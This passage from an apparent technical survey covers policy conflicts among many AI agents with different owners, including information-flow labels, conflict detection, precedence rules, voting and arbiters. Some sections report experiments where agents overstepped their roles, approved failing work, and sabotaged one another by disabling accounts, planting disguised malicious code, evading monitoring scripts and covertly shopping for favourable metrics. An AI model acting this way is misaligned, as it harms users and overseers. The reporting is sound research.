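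Excluding every pair is often stricter than necessary. The purchasing company's five departments form ten pairs, but five exclusions are enough to enforce both of its rules. Someone in quality control can then also work in the warehouse. But it can be hard to tell whether a given set of exclusions is enough, even when the goal is only to stop one person from holding every permission. Several roles may grant the same permission, so there can be many ways to collect them all. Li and colleagues show how to translate the question into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing software can usually solve quickly.

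These checks look at who holds which permissions at a given moment, so they can miss changes over time. Suppose Bob places an order, loses the permission to order and then receives the permission to pay. He never holds both permissions at once, yet he can pay for his own order. A similar gap exists in systems that forbid combining two roles only within one login session, because a person can do one step, log out and log back in with the other role to do the next. To close these gaps, the host has to record who performed each step of each task.

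One owner can run several AI agents, so a rule that requires three agents might involve only one owner. If the rule is meant to make separate parties agree, the host has to count owners instead of agents.

The host also has to enforce the roles. Kim and colleagues compared teams that were only told their roles with teams whose roles the operating system enforced. Verifiers tried to edit the Executor's code 256 times with instructions alone and 72 times with enforcement. Both kinds of team passed a similar share of tasks, so an operator would not have noticed the difference from the results alone.

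Even with enforced roles, a second agent may not effectively check the first agent's work. In a related experiment, Verifiers that gave a verdict approved 49% of the submissions that an automatic grader had failed. The figure falls to 22% when runs without a verdict are included. Requiring a minimum number of agents ensures that several take part, but not that any of them examines the others' work carefully.

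### Information that agents pass along

Suppose Records may tell Billing which treatment a patient received, because the invoice has to list it. Billing may tell Booking why an invoice is unpaid, so that Booking can send a reminder. Records' owner forbids Booking from learning about treatments. If Billing tells Booking that an invoice for chemotherapy is waiting for the insurer, Booking learns the patient's treatment. Records and Booking never exchanged a message, and each message went to an agent its sender was allowed to message.

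The host can look for such routes by drawing an arrow wherever one agent may send information to another, then following the arrows. The path from Records through Billing to Booking shows that information about a treatment could reach Booking. The host could cut one of the links, but that would also block harmless messages. If fifty agents share documents and calendars, information from almost any agent could probably reach almost any other, so cutting every risky route would leave few links.

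A more selective method, information-flow control, labels each piece of data with restrictions, keeps the label when a program copies or changes the data, and checks it before the data goes anywhere. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea to Denning's 1976 work and describes recent systems that apply it to AI agents. In the clinic, the treatment would have a label allowing only Records and Billing to receive it. If Billing tried to mention the treatment to Booking, the host would check the label and stop the message.

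*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that, before the agents start, registers each sensitive record with its owner, category, text and the parties that may receive it. When an agent writes a summary or paraphrase, the new text inherits the labels of all the records it draws on.

A cautious way to combine labels is to intersect the lists of permitted recipients. If one record may go to Booking and Billing and another to Billing and Records, a summary of both may go only to Billing:

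{Booking, Billing} ∩ {Billing, Records} = {Billing}

Labels would also extend a ban on storing patient files in the US cloud to any summary of those files, whichever agents wrote it.

Quotas turn a shared budget into limits on individual agents. Similarly, labels on information let the host check each message using only its label and recipient, without knowing how many agents the information has already passed through.

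Labels are hard to track accurately through a language model. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), when a model receives data from several sources, the host currently has to assume that the output carries all of their labels. This leads to "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every restriction. If Billing has read thirty patients' files in one session, its next message inherits all thirty labels, even if the message only gives the clinic's opening hours.

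The clinic could reduce the problem by starting a new session for each patient. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much an output reveals about each source. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* uses a language model to compare the outgoing text with the protected records that the agent may have drawn on, and to judge whether the text reveals any of them. The model can recognize a paraphrase or a coded reference that a search for names and numbers would miss. But its judgment can be wrong, so this check provides less certainty than strict labels.

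*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* proposes marking the agents as well as the data. In its main example, a financial firm has an information barrier that is supposed to keep its advisory agent's knowledge separate from its trading agent's. The advisory agent reads confidential data about a pending deal, then delegates a task to the trading agent. The trading agent's answer may contain related information, which the advisory agent would then hold alongside the confidential data. The two agents would together have crossed the barrier, even though neither broke a rule on its own.

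To prevent this, the firm tags the data on each side of the barrier. A policy engine must approve every action in advance. It records when an agent has read data from one side and blocks that agent's later actions involving the other side. The engine needs a record shared across all agents, because no single agent's history contains everything relevant. When an agent delegates a task, the answer should come back with at least the helper's barrier tags and the highest sensitivity level of the data the helper used. Otherwise the first agent could receive restricted information without the engine detecting it. The paper leaves open what else should come back.

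In the clinic, reading a treatment would give Billing a tag, and the engine would then block Billing's messages to Booking for the rest of the task. This is simpler than labeling every text, because the engine only has to store a few tags for each agent, but it would also block harmless messages, such as one about opening hours. Neither method covers what an agent can work out for itself. For instance, Booking could infer a patient's treatment from a weekly appointment in the chemotherapy room.

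The proposal includes no experiments, and two of its three authors work for Kyvvu, a company that builds such an engine. The proposal also assumes that one organization governs all the agents. In the clinic, three owners would have to let a single engine monitor what their agents read and whom they contact.

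## When the agents have too little left in common

Adding a policy can shrink the set of actions that all the policies permit, but never enlarge it. If each agent's policy permits 90% of actions, independently of the others, n agents have 0.9ⁿ of all actions in common. The last column of the table gives the chance that the agents can still do a task that has ten possible methods.

| Agents | Actions they all permit | Chance that at least one of ten ways remains |
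|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 35% | 99% |
| 20 | 12% | 73% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% |

Real policies are not independent, so the share of actions that all the agents permit can be higher or lower than these figures. Owners who follow the same law or copy the same template forbid many of the same actions. If fifty policies all forbid the same 10%, the agents still have 90% in common. Owners with different concerns tend to forbid different actions, so their agents have less in common. If ten policies each forbid a different tenth of all actions, no action is permitted by all ten. In the clinic, each policy permits two of the three storage places. If the policies were independent, we would expect all three to permit about 30% of places, but they have none in common because each forbids a different place.

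The formula is therefore only a rough guide to how many agents a host can support. An operator who has the actual policies should intersect them instead.

### Small risks that add up

Policies that give risk scores instead of yes-or-no answers have a similar problem. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, each policy gives a proposed action a score from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the action would violate that policy. The policy engine combines the scores π₁ to πₙ into one:

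v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Ten policies that each give a score of 5% produce a combined score of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An engine that blocks anything above 30% will block this action, although each policy's score is far below that threshold. With fifty such policies, the combined score is 92%.

The 40% total is the true probability of a violation only if the violations are independent. Suppose all ten policies guard against the same risk, that an email might contain a patient's name. The chance that the email breaks any of them may then be close to 5%. If no two violations can happen together, the chance is the sum of the scores, 50%. The true probability can be anywhere from 5% to 50%, so 40% is near the top of the range. A rule like SARC's, which counts only the largest of several overlapping penalties, would give a total of 5%.

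Yes-or-no policies don't accumulate this way. A permission scores 0 and a prohibition scores 1, and the combined score is 1 if any policy forbids the action and 0 otherwise.

The scores may not be real probabilities either. In the paper's engine, they indicate how serious a concern is, and nobody has yet calibrated them against actual violations. The paper recommends first running a new policy in a flag-only mode, in which the engine records scores without acting on them. An operator could also log the largest single score next to the total. A high total with only low individual scores suggests that small concerns have added up, and the engine could pause the action for a person to review instead of blocking it.

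### Finding the policies that clash

If the agents have no option left, the operator first needs to know which policies are responsible. Suppose the clinic adds a fourth agent, Intake, which registers new patients and whose policy permits all three storage places. The four policies have no place in common. To find a minimal conflict, the host leaves out one policy at a time and checks the rest:

| Policy left out | What the remaining policies all permit | What the host does |
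|---|---|---|
| Booking | On site | Puts Booking back |
| Billing | EU cloud | Puts Billing back |
| Records | US cloud | Puts Records back |
| Intake | Nothing | Leaves Intake out for good |

Booking, Billing and Records remain, and they form a minimal conflict. This method, called deletion filtering, takes at most one check per policy. The host never has to retest a policy it has put back, because if the other policies were compatible without it, they will still be compatible after the host removes more of them.

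A minimal conflict over one choice has no more members than there are options, so the operator of a host with fifty agents and three storage places would have to contact at most three owners. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) proves that the same limit holds even if the agents may choose among the options at random.

The host can then repeat the procedure on the individual rules in those policies. If each of the 50 policies has 50 rules, testing every rule would take 2,500 checks. Finding the three policies first takes 50 checks, and testing their rules takes another 150.

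A group may have more than one minimal conflict. Suppose Intake's policy permits only the EU cloud. Billing forbids the EU cloud, so Billing and Intake now conflict, and the conflict among Booking, Billing and Records remains. Deletion filtering returns only one of the two, depending on the order in which the host tests the policies, so the host has to check again after resolving a conflict.

A repair is a set of policies or rules that the operator sets aside so that the agents can satisfy the rest. As *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) explains for conflicting goals, a repair must include at least one member of every minimal conflict. Setting aside Billing's policy resolves both of the clinic's conflicts and leaves the EU cloud as an option. Setting aside Booking's and Intake's policies also resolves both, and leaves on-site storage as an option. Neither would be enough alone,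 so this repair needs both, but it affects two owners instead of one.

*Let's Talk This Out* (2026) points to a standard way of finding the smallest repair. A solver looks for the largest set of rules that can all hold together, and the rules left out of that set are the repair.

### Telling the owners

An agent or owner told only that no option exists has to guess what to change. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, tested how much it helps to name the clashing rules. Language models translated puzzles, such as rosters and seating plans, into formal rules for a solver. When the solver found no solution, the model received either only the error message or a minimal set of clashing rules, and could then revise its rules.

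Fourteen of the puzzles had no solution. With the bare message, DeepSeek-V3.2 invented a solution to 11 of them (79%), because it kept weakening real rules until the solver returned something. With the minimal conflict, it invented a solution to only one (7%). Gemma 4 31B invented none with either message, so the benefit may be small for agents that run on stronger models. Each puzzle also had only one author, and no rule had an owner who wanted to keep it.

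Sarkar's message told the model that one of the named rules might misstate the problem, or that all of them might be right and the problem impossible. Owners need the same two explanations. Booking's owner may have left "on site" off the list by mistake, and adding it would end the conflict without a concession from anyone. If the owners want to keep their policies private, the host can show each owner only their own rule that contributes to the conflict.

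### Leaving an agent out or splitting the task

If all the rules are intentional, a smaller group may still be able to do the task. For one choice among a few options, the host can easily find the largest compatible group by counting how many policies permit each option and picking the option with the highest count. With the permissive version of Intake, each storage place suits three of the four agents.

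Numeric ranges are almost as easy. Teh and Goldberg (2026) note in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* that sorting the ends of the ranges is enough. The host goes through the sorted list, adding one to a count where a range begins and subtracting one after a range ends. Booking, Billing and Records permit the clinic to keep the summary for 60 to 90 days. If Intake permits only 7 to 30 days, the count is highest between 60 and 90 days, where everyone but Intake agrees.

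Leaving an agent out does not override its policy. If Billing takes no part, Booking and Records can write a summary without invoices and store it in the EU cloud. Billing's owner can't use the joint summary, but nobody breaks Billing's rules. This holds only if the summary contains no data that Billing's owner has restricted, since rules attached to data apply no matter who handles it.

The clinic could also keep all three agents by splitting the summary into parts, each written by two of them. Booking and Billing would store appointments and charges in the US cloud, Booking and Records would store appointments and treatments in the EU cloud, and Billing and Records would store treatments and charges on site. Someone who needs the whole summary would have to look in several places, and the software that combines the parts would need permission from all three owners.

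Splitting the task helps more on hosts with more agents. Under the 90% assumption, ten agents have 35% of actions in common, but if the task divides into five parts with two agents each, every pair has 81% in common.

### Giving up preferences before hard rules

Some rules are really preferences. Booking's owner may forbid on-site storage only because the clinic's server is slow. If Booking gives up this rule, all three agents can store the summary on site.

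The policy has to show which rules can give way. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) uses a policy language that separates strict rules from "normally" rules, which allow exceptions, and lets policy writers state which of two rules takes priority. Booking's owner could write that its agent normally may not store summaries on site. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* separates hard rules from preferences. Hard rules and a ceiling on risk determine which actions are allowed, and the agent picks the most useful of them. A preference can therefore change the agent's choice but never leave it without an allowed action.

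Owners have a reason to exaggerate how strict their rules are, because a rule labeled "hard" stays in force when others are relaxed. An operator could ask owners to justify each hard rule, for example by citing a law or a contract. Collecting the labels before a conflict arises also helps, because owners don't yet know which label would favor them. Relaxing even a preference requires permission from someone with the authority to give it.

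### Why the smallest repair can be hard to find

Detecting a conflict can be quick even when finding the smallest repair is slow. Heng shows this with the rules about backups in two buildings, each of which requires two agents to use the same building or different ones. The host can detect a conflict by placing one backup and following the rules from there, because each rule determines where the next backup goes.

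To find the smallest repair, the host has to compare different ways of placing the backups. Suppose every rule requires two agents to keep their backups in different buildings. A placement then breaks every rule between agents whose backups share a building. The smallest repair therefore comes from the placement that puts the backups in different buildings for as many rules as possible.

- With three agents and a rule for each pair, at most two of the three rules can hold, so one has to change.
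- With four agents and a rule for each pair, two backups in each building satisfy four of the six rules, so two have to change.

These cases are easy because every pair has a rule and an even split is best. When only some pairs have rules, the best split depends on the whole pattern, and fifty agents can be split between two buildings in more than 500 trillion ways. Finding the best split is called the Max-Cut problem. It is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody has found a fast way to solve. Some patterns do have a fast method, such as those the operator can draw with agents as points and rules as lines that never cross.

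Heng concludes that a host should check agreements before committing them instead of repairing conflicts afterward. If the host tests each new agreement between two owners before accepting it, the accepted agreements never contradict one another, and any contradiction must come from the new one. This takes little work, but it favors earlier agreements, so the host may reject an important new agreement because it contradicts a trivial older one.

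NP-hardness describes the worst case, so an operator can still try to find the smallest repair. For the clinic's single choice of a storage place, finding it takes three counts, one for each place. Solvers can often handle larger problems too. The smallest repair isn't always the best, because setting aside two preferences usually does less harm than setting aside one legal duty. An operator can give each rule a weight and have the solver find the repair with the lowest total weight.

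### Choosing at random

Some rules limit an average and not each individual action. Teh and Goldberg study how to satisfy such rules by randomizing, using the example of a developer with two versions of a chatbot:

| Version | Harmful replies to risky prompts | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.2% | 12% |
| Lenient | 1% | 2% |
| Two-thirds strict, one-third lenient | 0.47% | 8.7% |

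A safety team accepts at most 0.5% harmful replies, and a hospital accepts at most 9% refusals. Neither version satisfies both limits, but the mixture does. If a regulator then sets a limit of 0.3% on harmful replies, at least 87.5% of conversations must go to the strict version. The hospital's limit allows at most 70%, so no mixture satisfies all three limits.

The developer then cannot satisfy every stakeholder. Teh and Goldberg look for the lottery, a probability for each option, that the fewest stakeholders reject. In the example, sending between 62.5% and 70% of conversations to the strict version fails only the regulator, while sending 87.5% or more fails only the hospital. Both count as one rejection, so the method cannot choose between them, even though breaking a regulator's limit may be illegal and failing the hospital may only lose a customer. In a companion paper, they instead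 minimize how far the lottery falls short of the limits. This method distinguishes a slight breach from a severe one, but it can leave many stakeholders just below their limits.

Finding the best lottery is also hard in general. Teh and Goldberg prove that even when the developer knows every limit, no fast method can always get arbitrarily close to the fewest possible rejections, unless every NP problem has a fast solution.

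Minimal conflicts make the search manageable when there are few options and few rejections. Any lottery must fail at least one member of each minimal conflict, and with m options a minimal conflict has at most m members. The method finds one minimal conflict, tries leaving out each member in turn, and repeats on what remains. With three options and up to two rejections, it follows at most 3 × 3 = 9 branches, whereas trying every pair among fifty agents would mean checking 1,225 pairs.

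The developer proposes a mixture, and each stakeholder answers yes or no without having to reveal their limits. In simulations with 500 stakeholders and three options, a lottery based on a random sample of 120 averaged fewer than ten more rejections than the best possible lottery. But if the developer always consults the same people, there is no guarantee for anyone else. On a host with fifty agents, the operator can ask every owner instead of sampling.

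Randomizing would not solve the clinic's storage conflict. If the clinic picks one of the three places at random for each summary, each owner's rule holds two-thirds of the time. Heng proves that no other lottery gives all three owners a better chance. But the lottery only spreads the violations among the owners, because every summary still breaks exactly one owner's rule.

Splitting the summaries evenly among the three places would work if the owners had set limits on averages. If each owner accepts up to 40% of summaries in the place it dislikes, sending a third to each place satisfies everyone. If each accepts only 30%, the three limits add up to 90%, and the clinic has nowhere to put the remaining tenth.

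A hard rule is the special case in which the limit is zero, so an owner with such a rule accepts a lottery only if it can never select a forbidden option. Li and Shen observe that when every owner has a hard rule, a lottery can satisfy them all only if each option it might select suits everyone. The agents could then choose one of those options directly, so a lottery is unnecessary when a shared option exists and can't help when none does.

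Randomizing is therefore acceptable when the owners have agreed to limits on averages, the agents will make the choice many times, and no single outcome is forbidden. It can be acceptable under a limit on average refusals or delays, but not under a ban on sending patient files abroad, because sending even one file breaks the ban.

### Should one agent be able to block the rest?

Strict intersection guarantees that the agents never jointly do anything a participating owner has forbidden. An owner can let its agent join a host without trusting the other owners or knowing who will arrive later, since new policies can only narrow what the group may do. A hospital or a bank might refuse to join on any other terms.

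The drawback is that every participant has a veto. Teh and Goldberg note that "a single demanding agent can rule out every lottery", and one can rule out every ordinary choice too. Owners who made a mistake or want to extract a concession also have this veto. If each policy has a 2% chance of mistakenly blocking a given task, independently of the others, at least one will block it 64% of the time with fifty agents, compared with 4% with two.

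Refusing is not always safe either. If the law requires the clinic to store the summary by midnight, doing nothing also breaks a rule. In this case, strict intersection satisfies every prohibition but not the obligation to store the summary.

Letting the agents talk until they all consent is not a dependable way around the veto. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had language-model agents try to agree on a number when none of them cared which one. The agents did not reliably agree even when all were honest, larger groups did worse, and a few disruptive agents lowered the success rate further. Agents that represent owners with opposing rules have a harder task.

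Strict intersection is easiest to justify for hard rules, especially when a violation would be irreversible, as with leaked patient files. It is hard to justify for preferences, because a veto lets one owner stop everyone's work over a minor inconvenience. An operator can keep the veto for hard rules and reduce how often it matters by correcting mistakes, involving fewer agents in each task and letting preferences give way. If the hard rules still leave no option, the host should refuse the action and send the minimal conflict to someone with the authority to resolve it. If refusing would break an obligation, the host should refuse and escalate early enough for that person to act before the deadline.

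## Who decides a conflict

If the clinic's agents must store the whole patient summary in one place, someone has to choose whose rule gives way: Billing's for the EU cloud, Records' for the US cloud or Booking's for on-site storage. The clinic could leave that choice to the agents, fix it in advance with a precedence rule, hold a vote, write a common policy that settles it, or give it to an arbiter, which could be a program or a person.

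Whoever decides also needs the authority to set a rule aside. In the clinic, the three owners must have agreed beforehand to grant that authority. Otherwise, even a sensible decision breaks an owner's rule, and the host can only refuse.

### Leaving it to the agents

Letting the agents sort out a conflict takes the least preparation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this approach. Three instances of the same Claude model were each told to rewrite the same Python backend in a different language. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, the backend was on a fourth, and no agent knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

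All the models soon treated the others' interference as deliberate and began to sabotage one another. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone.

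Some runs ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. Others ended when all but one agent gave up, or when all three agreed to a truce. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But some Mythos 5 runs reached a truce only after one agent had locked the others out. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful action more quickly.

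In many of the truces, the agents realized that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They removed their malicious code, apologized in shared files, and asked a human to step in. This is a good outcome because it passes the decision to someone who may have the authority to make it.

Other truces are more troubling. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament to see which language performed best. In one, the Rust agent looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favor Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents gave up the codebase and dropped their users' instructions. The clinic's agents could settle their conflict in the same way by choosing the fastest service, the US cloud, which would put patient data where Records' policy forbids it.

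The agents in the experiment had enough rights on the shared machine to lock one another out, so a host that grants fewer rights would prevent the worst tactics. All three agents in each run used the same model, so the results may not apply to agents from different companies.

A host can also change the agents' incentives. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, an article by Tewolde published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, compares several ways to do this. Six language models played five games against one another, making more than 50,000 decisions. Most of the games were social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. A score of 0 means everyone acted selfishly, and 1 means full cooperation.

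| Mechanism | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agents play once | 0.072 |
| Reputation, long histories | New partners also see how an agent's past partners treated others | 0.227 |
| Reputation, short histories | New partners see an agent's own recent behavior | 0.321 |
| Repetition | The same agents meet again | 0.587 |
| Mediation | Agents can let a third party choose for them, depending on who else does so | 0.695 |
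| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 0.801 |

Tewolde and his co-authors prove that repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts can all, in theory, sustain cooperation if some outcome is better for every player than a stable selfish one. The clinic's shared server meets this condition because each agent gains by making more database calls, but all do worse if the server is overloaded. A contract that charges an agent for exceeding its share could help.

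The storage conflict is different because no place is acceptable to all three owners. A payment could resolve it only if Booking's rule is a preference that its owner allows the agent to trade away. The players in these games were also self-interested opponents, not agents cooperating on a joint task. Tewolde describes the ranking as a starting point because the study tested only one or two versions of each mechanism.

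### Precedence rules

A precedence rule settles whose policy wins before a conflict arises. It adds almost no delay, and owners know the terms before their agents join. But rules that work for each pair of agents may not work for the group. Suppose the clinic's owners make three agreements:

- Booking yields to Billing.
- Billing yields to Records.
- Records yields to Booking.

Each agreement settles any dispute between its two agents, but together the agreements form a cycle. If the agents choose the EU cloud, Billing objects that Booking should have yielded, which would mean on-site storage. Booking then objects that Records should have yielded, which would mean the US cloud. Records then objects that Billing should have yielded, which leads back to the EU cloud.

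A single ranking of all the agents cannot form a cycle, because each agent has one position. The host starts with the top agent's permission set and intersects it with the others in order, skipping any policy that would leave nothing. If Records is first, Billing second and Booking third, intersecting the Records and Billing sets leaves only on-site storage. Booking's policy would remove that option, so the host skips Booking's policy. At least one option remains as long as the top agent permits one.

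Cycles become harder to avoid as agents join. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n agents can settle its precedence in two ways. Of all the possible patterns, only n! match a ranking (n! is the number of ways to put n agents in order). If a coin toss decided each agreement, the chance of having no cycle would be

n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2)

If each pair of agents decides at random which of the two prevails, the chance that their agreements contain no cycle is 75% for three agents, 12% for five and about one in ten million for ten. Real agreements aren't random, and owners who all defer to the same law or the same senior partner will produce fewer cycles. But ten agents need 45 agreements, and if these are negotiated separately, they are still unlikely to be consistent with one another.

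If every pair of agents has agreed which one yields, checking every group of three is enough to tell whether there is a cycle. Suppose A yields to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. A and C must also have an agreement. If C yields to A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If A yields to C, then A, C and D form one. The same argument reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three. If some pairs have no agreement, a cycle may involve ten agents without containing a smaller one.

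The host can check any set of agreements by repeatedly removing an agent that yields to no other remaining agent. If this removes every agent, the order of removal is a valid ranking. Otherwise, the remaining agents include a cycle.

Ranking agents is simple but crude, because a top agent's minor preference would override a lower agent's legal duty. An operator can rank the reasons behind the rules instead. For cases that go to a person, Besanson puts regulations above contracts and contracts above operational rules, with a fixed order for ties. The clinic could use the same order to decide which rule to set aside. If Records' ban on the US cloud comes from a law, Billing's ban on the EU cloud comes from a contract, and Booking avoids on-site storage only because the server is slow, the clinic sets aside Booking's rule.

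Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose a fixed order for all the rules that apply to a request:

1. The rule with the highest priority wins.
2. If priorities are equal, "deny" beats "approve", and "approve" beats "allow". Here "approve" means that the agent must wait for a person's approval.
3. If rules are still tied, the more specific one wins.
4. If they are equally specific, the engine compares their versions.

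If no rule matches, the engine denies the request. The rules that remain at the third step all have the same effect, so that step can change details such as who must give approval, but not the verdict.

If all the clinic's rules have equal priority, this system forbids all three places, because each has one denial. If the operator gives Booking's rules a lower priority, Billing's and Records' permissions for on-site storage outrank Booking's denial, but the other two places remain forbidden. So whoever assigns the priorities decides the conflict. If owners could set their own priorities, each would have a reason to pick the highest.

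Raghav and colleagues put priority first in their formal model, but when they describe their policy language, they say "deny" overrides "allow" without mentioning priority. The two versions give opposite results when a high-priority permission conflicts with a low-priority ban, so implementers also need to decide which version to follow.

AgenticRei ranks individual rules using meta-policies, which are rules about other rules. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, an organization forbids exporting regulated data, but a second rule permits the export if the agent has a credential from a named compliance authority. A meta-policy gives that permission priority over the ban. The clinic could give Billing's permission for on-site storage priority over Booking's ban, leaving the rest of Booking's policy in force.

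Each meta-policy has a name, so an auditor can see which one settled a conflict, and a higher authority can control it. But a meta-policy compares only two rules, so several meta-policies can form a cycle, just as agreements between agents can. An operator should run the removal test on the rules whenever someone adds a meta-policy. The operator doesn't need to rank every pair of rules in advance, because only pairs that appear in a minimal conflict need a decision.

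### Voting

A vote treats the owners as equals, so nobody has to rank them. In the clinic, a yes-or-no vote on each place gives a three-way tie, because two policies permit each place. Asking the owners to rank the places doesn't necessarily help:

| Owner of | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | EU cloud | US cloud | On site |
| Billing | US cloud | On site | EU cloud |
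| Records | On site | EU cloud | US cloud |

Two of the three owners prefer the EU cloud to the US cloud, two prefer the US cloud to on-site storage, and two prefer on-site storage to the EU cloud. Each owner's ranking is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

The clinic could force a result by voting between two places and then between the winner and the third. But the place that enters last would always win, so whoever sets the order of the votes would choose the outcome. If the first vote is between the two clouds, the EU cloud wins it and then loses to on-site storage. If the first vote is between the US cloud and on-site storage, the US cloud wins it and then loses to the EU cloud.

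Majorities can also contradict each other when the owners vote on linked rules. Suppose they vote separately on three proposals:

| Proposal | Booking | Billing | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary includes treatments | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Files that include treatments stay on site | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The summary stays on site | No | Yes | No | No |

Each owner's votes are consistent. Booking's owner wants treatments in the summary but no restriction on where it goes. Billing's owner accepts all three proposals. Records' owner would keep treatments on site but leave them out of the summary, which could then go to a cloud. But the combined results require the summary to include treatments, require any file that includes treatments to stay on site, and allow the summary to leave the site. No plan satisfies all three results, even though each had a clear majority.

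The clinic could avoid the contradiction by voting on only the first two proposals and deriving the third from them. The summary would then stay on site, although two of the three owners voted against that. The clinic could also vote on complete plans, each of which is consistent, but majority preferences among the plans can form a cycle, as they did for the three places.

Voting agents can also fail to use what they know. Anthropic tested groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, and the facts that favored the right one were split among them. In 400 trials per model, the agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with between 17% and 36% for groups of other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right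 nearly every time. If only the Records agent knows that the EU service is about to close, the other agents may vote without considering this, even after Records mentions it.

Agents that run on the same model may also vote alike because they share that model, even if the choice is a bad one, so their agreement may be weaker evidence for a choice than it seems. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a piece of their work exactly the same name. The host should also give each owner one vote, so that no owner can gain votes by adding agents.

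Even a fair vote allows two owners to override the third owner's hard rule, so voting is best kept for choosing among options that every policy permits, where the owners differ only in their preferences. In networks, Janz and colleagues expect voting to serve mainly as a component of other methods, for example to reach consensus among several agents that analyze the same data.

### One policy above all the agents

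A group can also place one common policy above its members' own policies. Naftaly Minsky, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, developed law-governed interaction to enforce such a policy, which he calls a law. Each agent sends and receives messages through a controller, a small trusted program that applies the law to each message. The controllers can work separately, so no central server has to approve every message.

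In 2003, Xuhui Ao and Minsky applied this idea to coalitions of companies. A coalition has one common law, and each member writes its own internal law as a refinement of it. A member can add restrictions or fill in details that the common law leaves open, but cannot contradict it. When Booking sends Billing a request, Booking's controller checks it under Booking's law and Billing's controller checks it under Billing's. Both laws conform to the common law, so the request must comply with that too.

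Nobody has to compare Booking's law with Billing's, or combine them into one policy, and the owners can keep their laws private. When a fiftieth member joins, it only has to conform to the common law, and the other 49 don't change anything.

To resolve the storage conflict, a common law must include a rule that decides it, such as requiring every member to permit on-site storage of joint files or ranking the members. Only forbidding certain places would not be enough. Booking's owner must accept the deciding rule or keep its agent out of the group.

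This moves the conflict to when the agent joins. Owners learn what they would have to give up while they can still refuse, and no arbiter has to override them later. But the members must agree on the common policy, or someone must have the power to impose it. Janz and colleagues add that no set of rules can cover every situation, so a host that relies on a common policy also needs a way to decide the remaining cases.

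### A central arbiter

An arbiter can decide cases that the rules don't settle in advance. He and Yu (2026), in *OpenKedge*, describe a program that stands between the agents and the systems they want to change:

1. An agent submits a proposal that describes the outcome it wants, instead of issuing a command.
2. The program checks the proposal against its policies and the current state of the system.
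3. It tests competing proposals in pairs. Two proposals conflict if they would put the same resource into incompatible states.
4. If two proposals conflict, the one with the higher priority wins. The program rejects proposals that are too old and sends exact ties to a person.
5. The winning agent gets a temporary credential that works only for the approved action, on the approved resource, for a limited time.

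The priority of a proposal depends on the agent or person that made it:

priority = α · authority + β · trust

Authority depends on the role, and trust is a score from 0 to 1 based on past performance. The operator chooses the weights α and β. Each proposal's priority is a single number, so priorities cannot form a cycle.

Some weights can let an agent overrule a human who has more authority. Suppose a human operator has authority 2 and trust 0.3, while an agent has authority 1 and trust 0.9. With α = 1 and β = 2, the human scores 2.6 and the agent 2.8, so the agent wins. Trust scores can differ by at most 1, so the party with more authority always wins if β is smaller than α times the smallest gap between two levels of authority. With α = 1 and whole-number levels, any β below 1 meets this condition.

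OpenKedge's conflict test compares only two proposals at a time. This works for the storage conflict if each agent proposes a different place, since any two of the proposals are incompatible. It doesn't work for the server's limit on database calls, which only all three agents together can exceed. The program can still refuse the third proposal when it checks the current state in the central record, but only if someone has written the limit into its policies and it has already counted the first two.

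The order of the comparisons matters too. Suppose A's proposal beats B's, and B's beats C's, but A's and C's are compatible. If the arbiter settles each pair separately, it rejects C's proposal because of B's, even though it also rejects B's. The arbiter can avoid this by considering the proposals in order of priority, highest first, and comparing each only with those it has already approved. It would then approve A's, reject B's and approve C's.

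He and Yu ran 10,000 simultaneous proposals through their prototype several times and got identical results each time. Checking a proposal against the policies took 11 milliseconds on average, and the system handled up to 3,200 changes a second. Such an arbiter is fast enough for fifty agents. The tests are weaker evidence that its decisions are good, because a fixed formula gives the same answer every time, even a wrong one. The program also ranks proposals rather than the rules they would break. If the Records agent has the highest priority and proposes the EU cloud, its proposal wins even though it breaks Billing's rule. To prevent that, the operator has to load every owner's policy into the program.

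Janz and colleagues describe ten kinds of method for resolving conflicts between network agents. The last column of the table applies each one to the clinic.

| Method | How it works | Example in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | A coordinator imposes a priority or divides the resource | The host sets aside Booking's rule |
| Combining utilities | A program picks the option with the best total score | Each owner scores the three places |
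| Markets | Agents bid for what they need | Agents buy database calls |
| Negotiation | Agents trade concessions | Booking accepts on-site storage in return for more calls |
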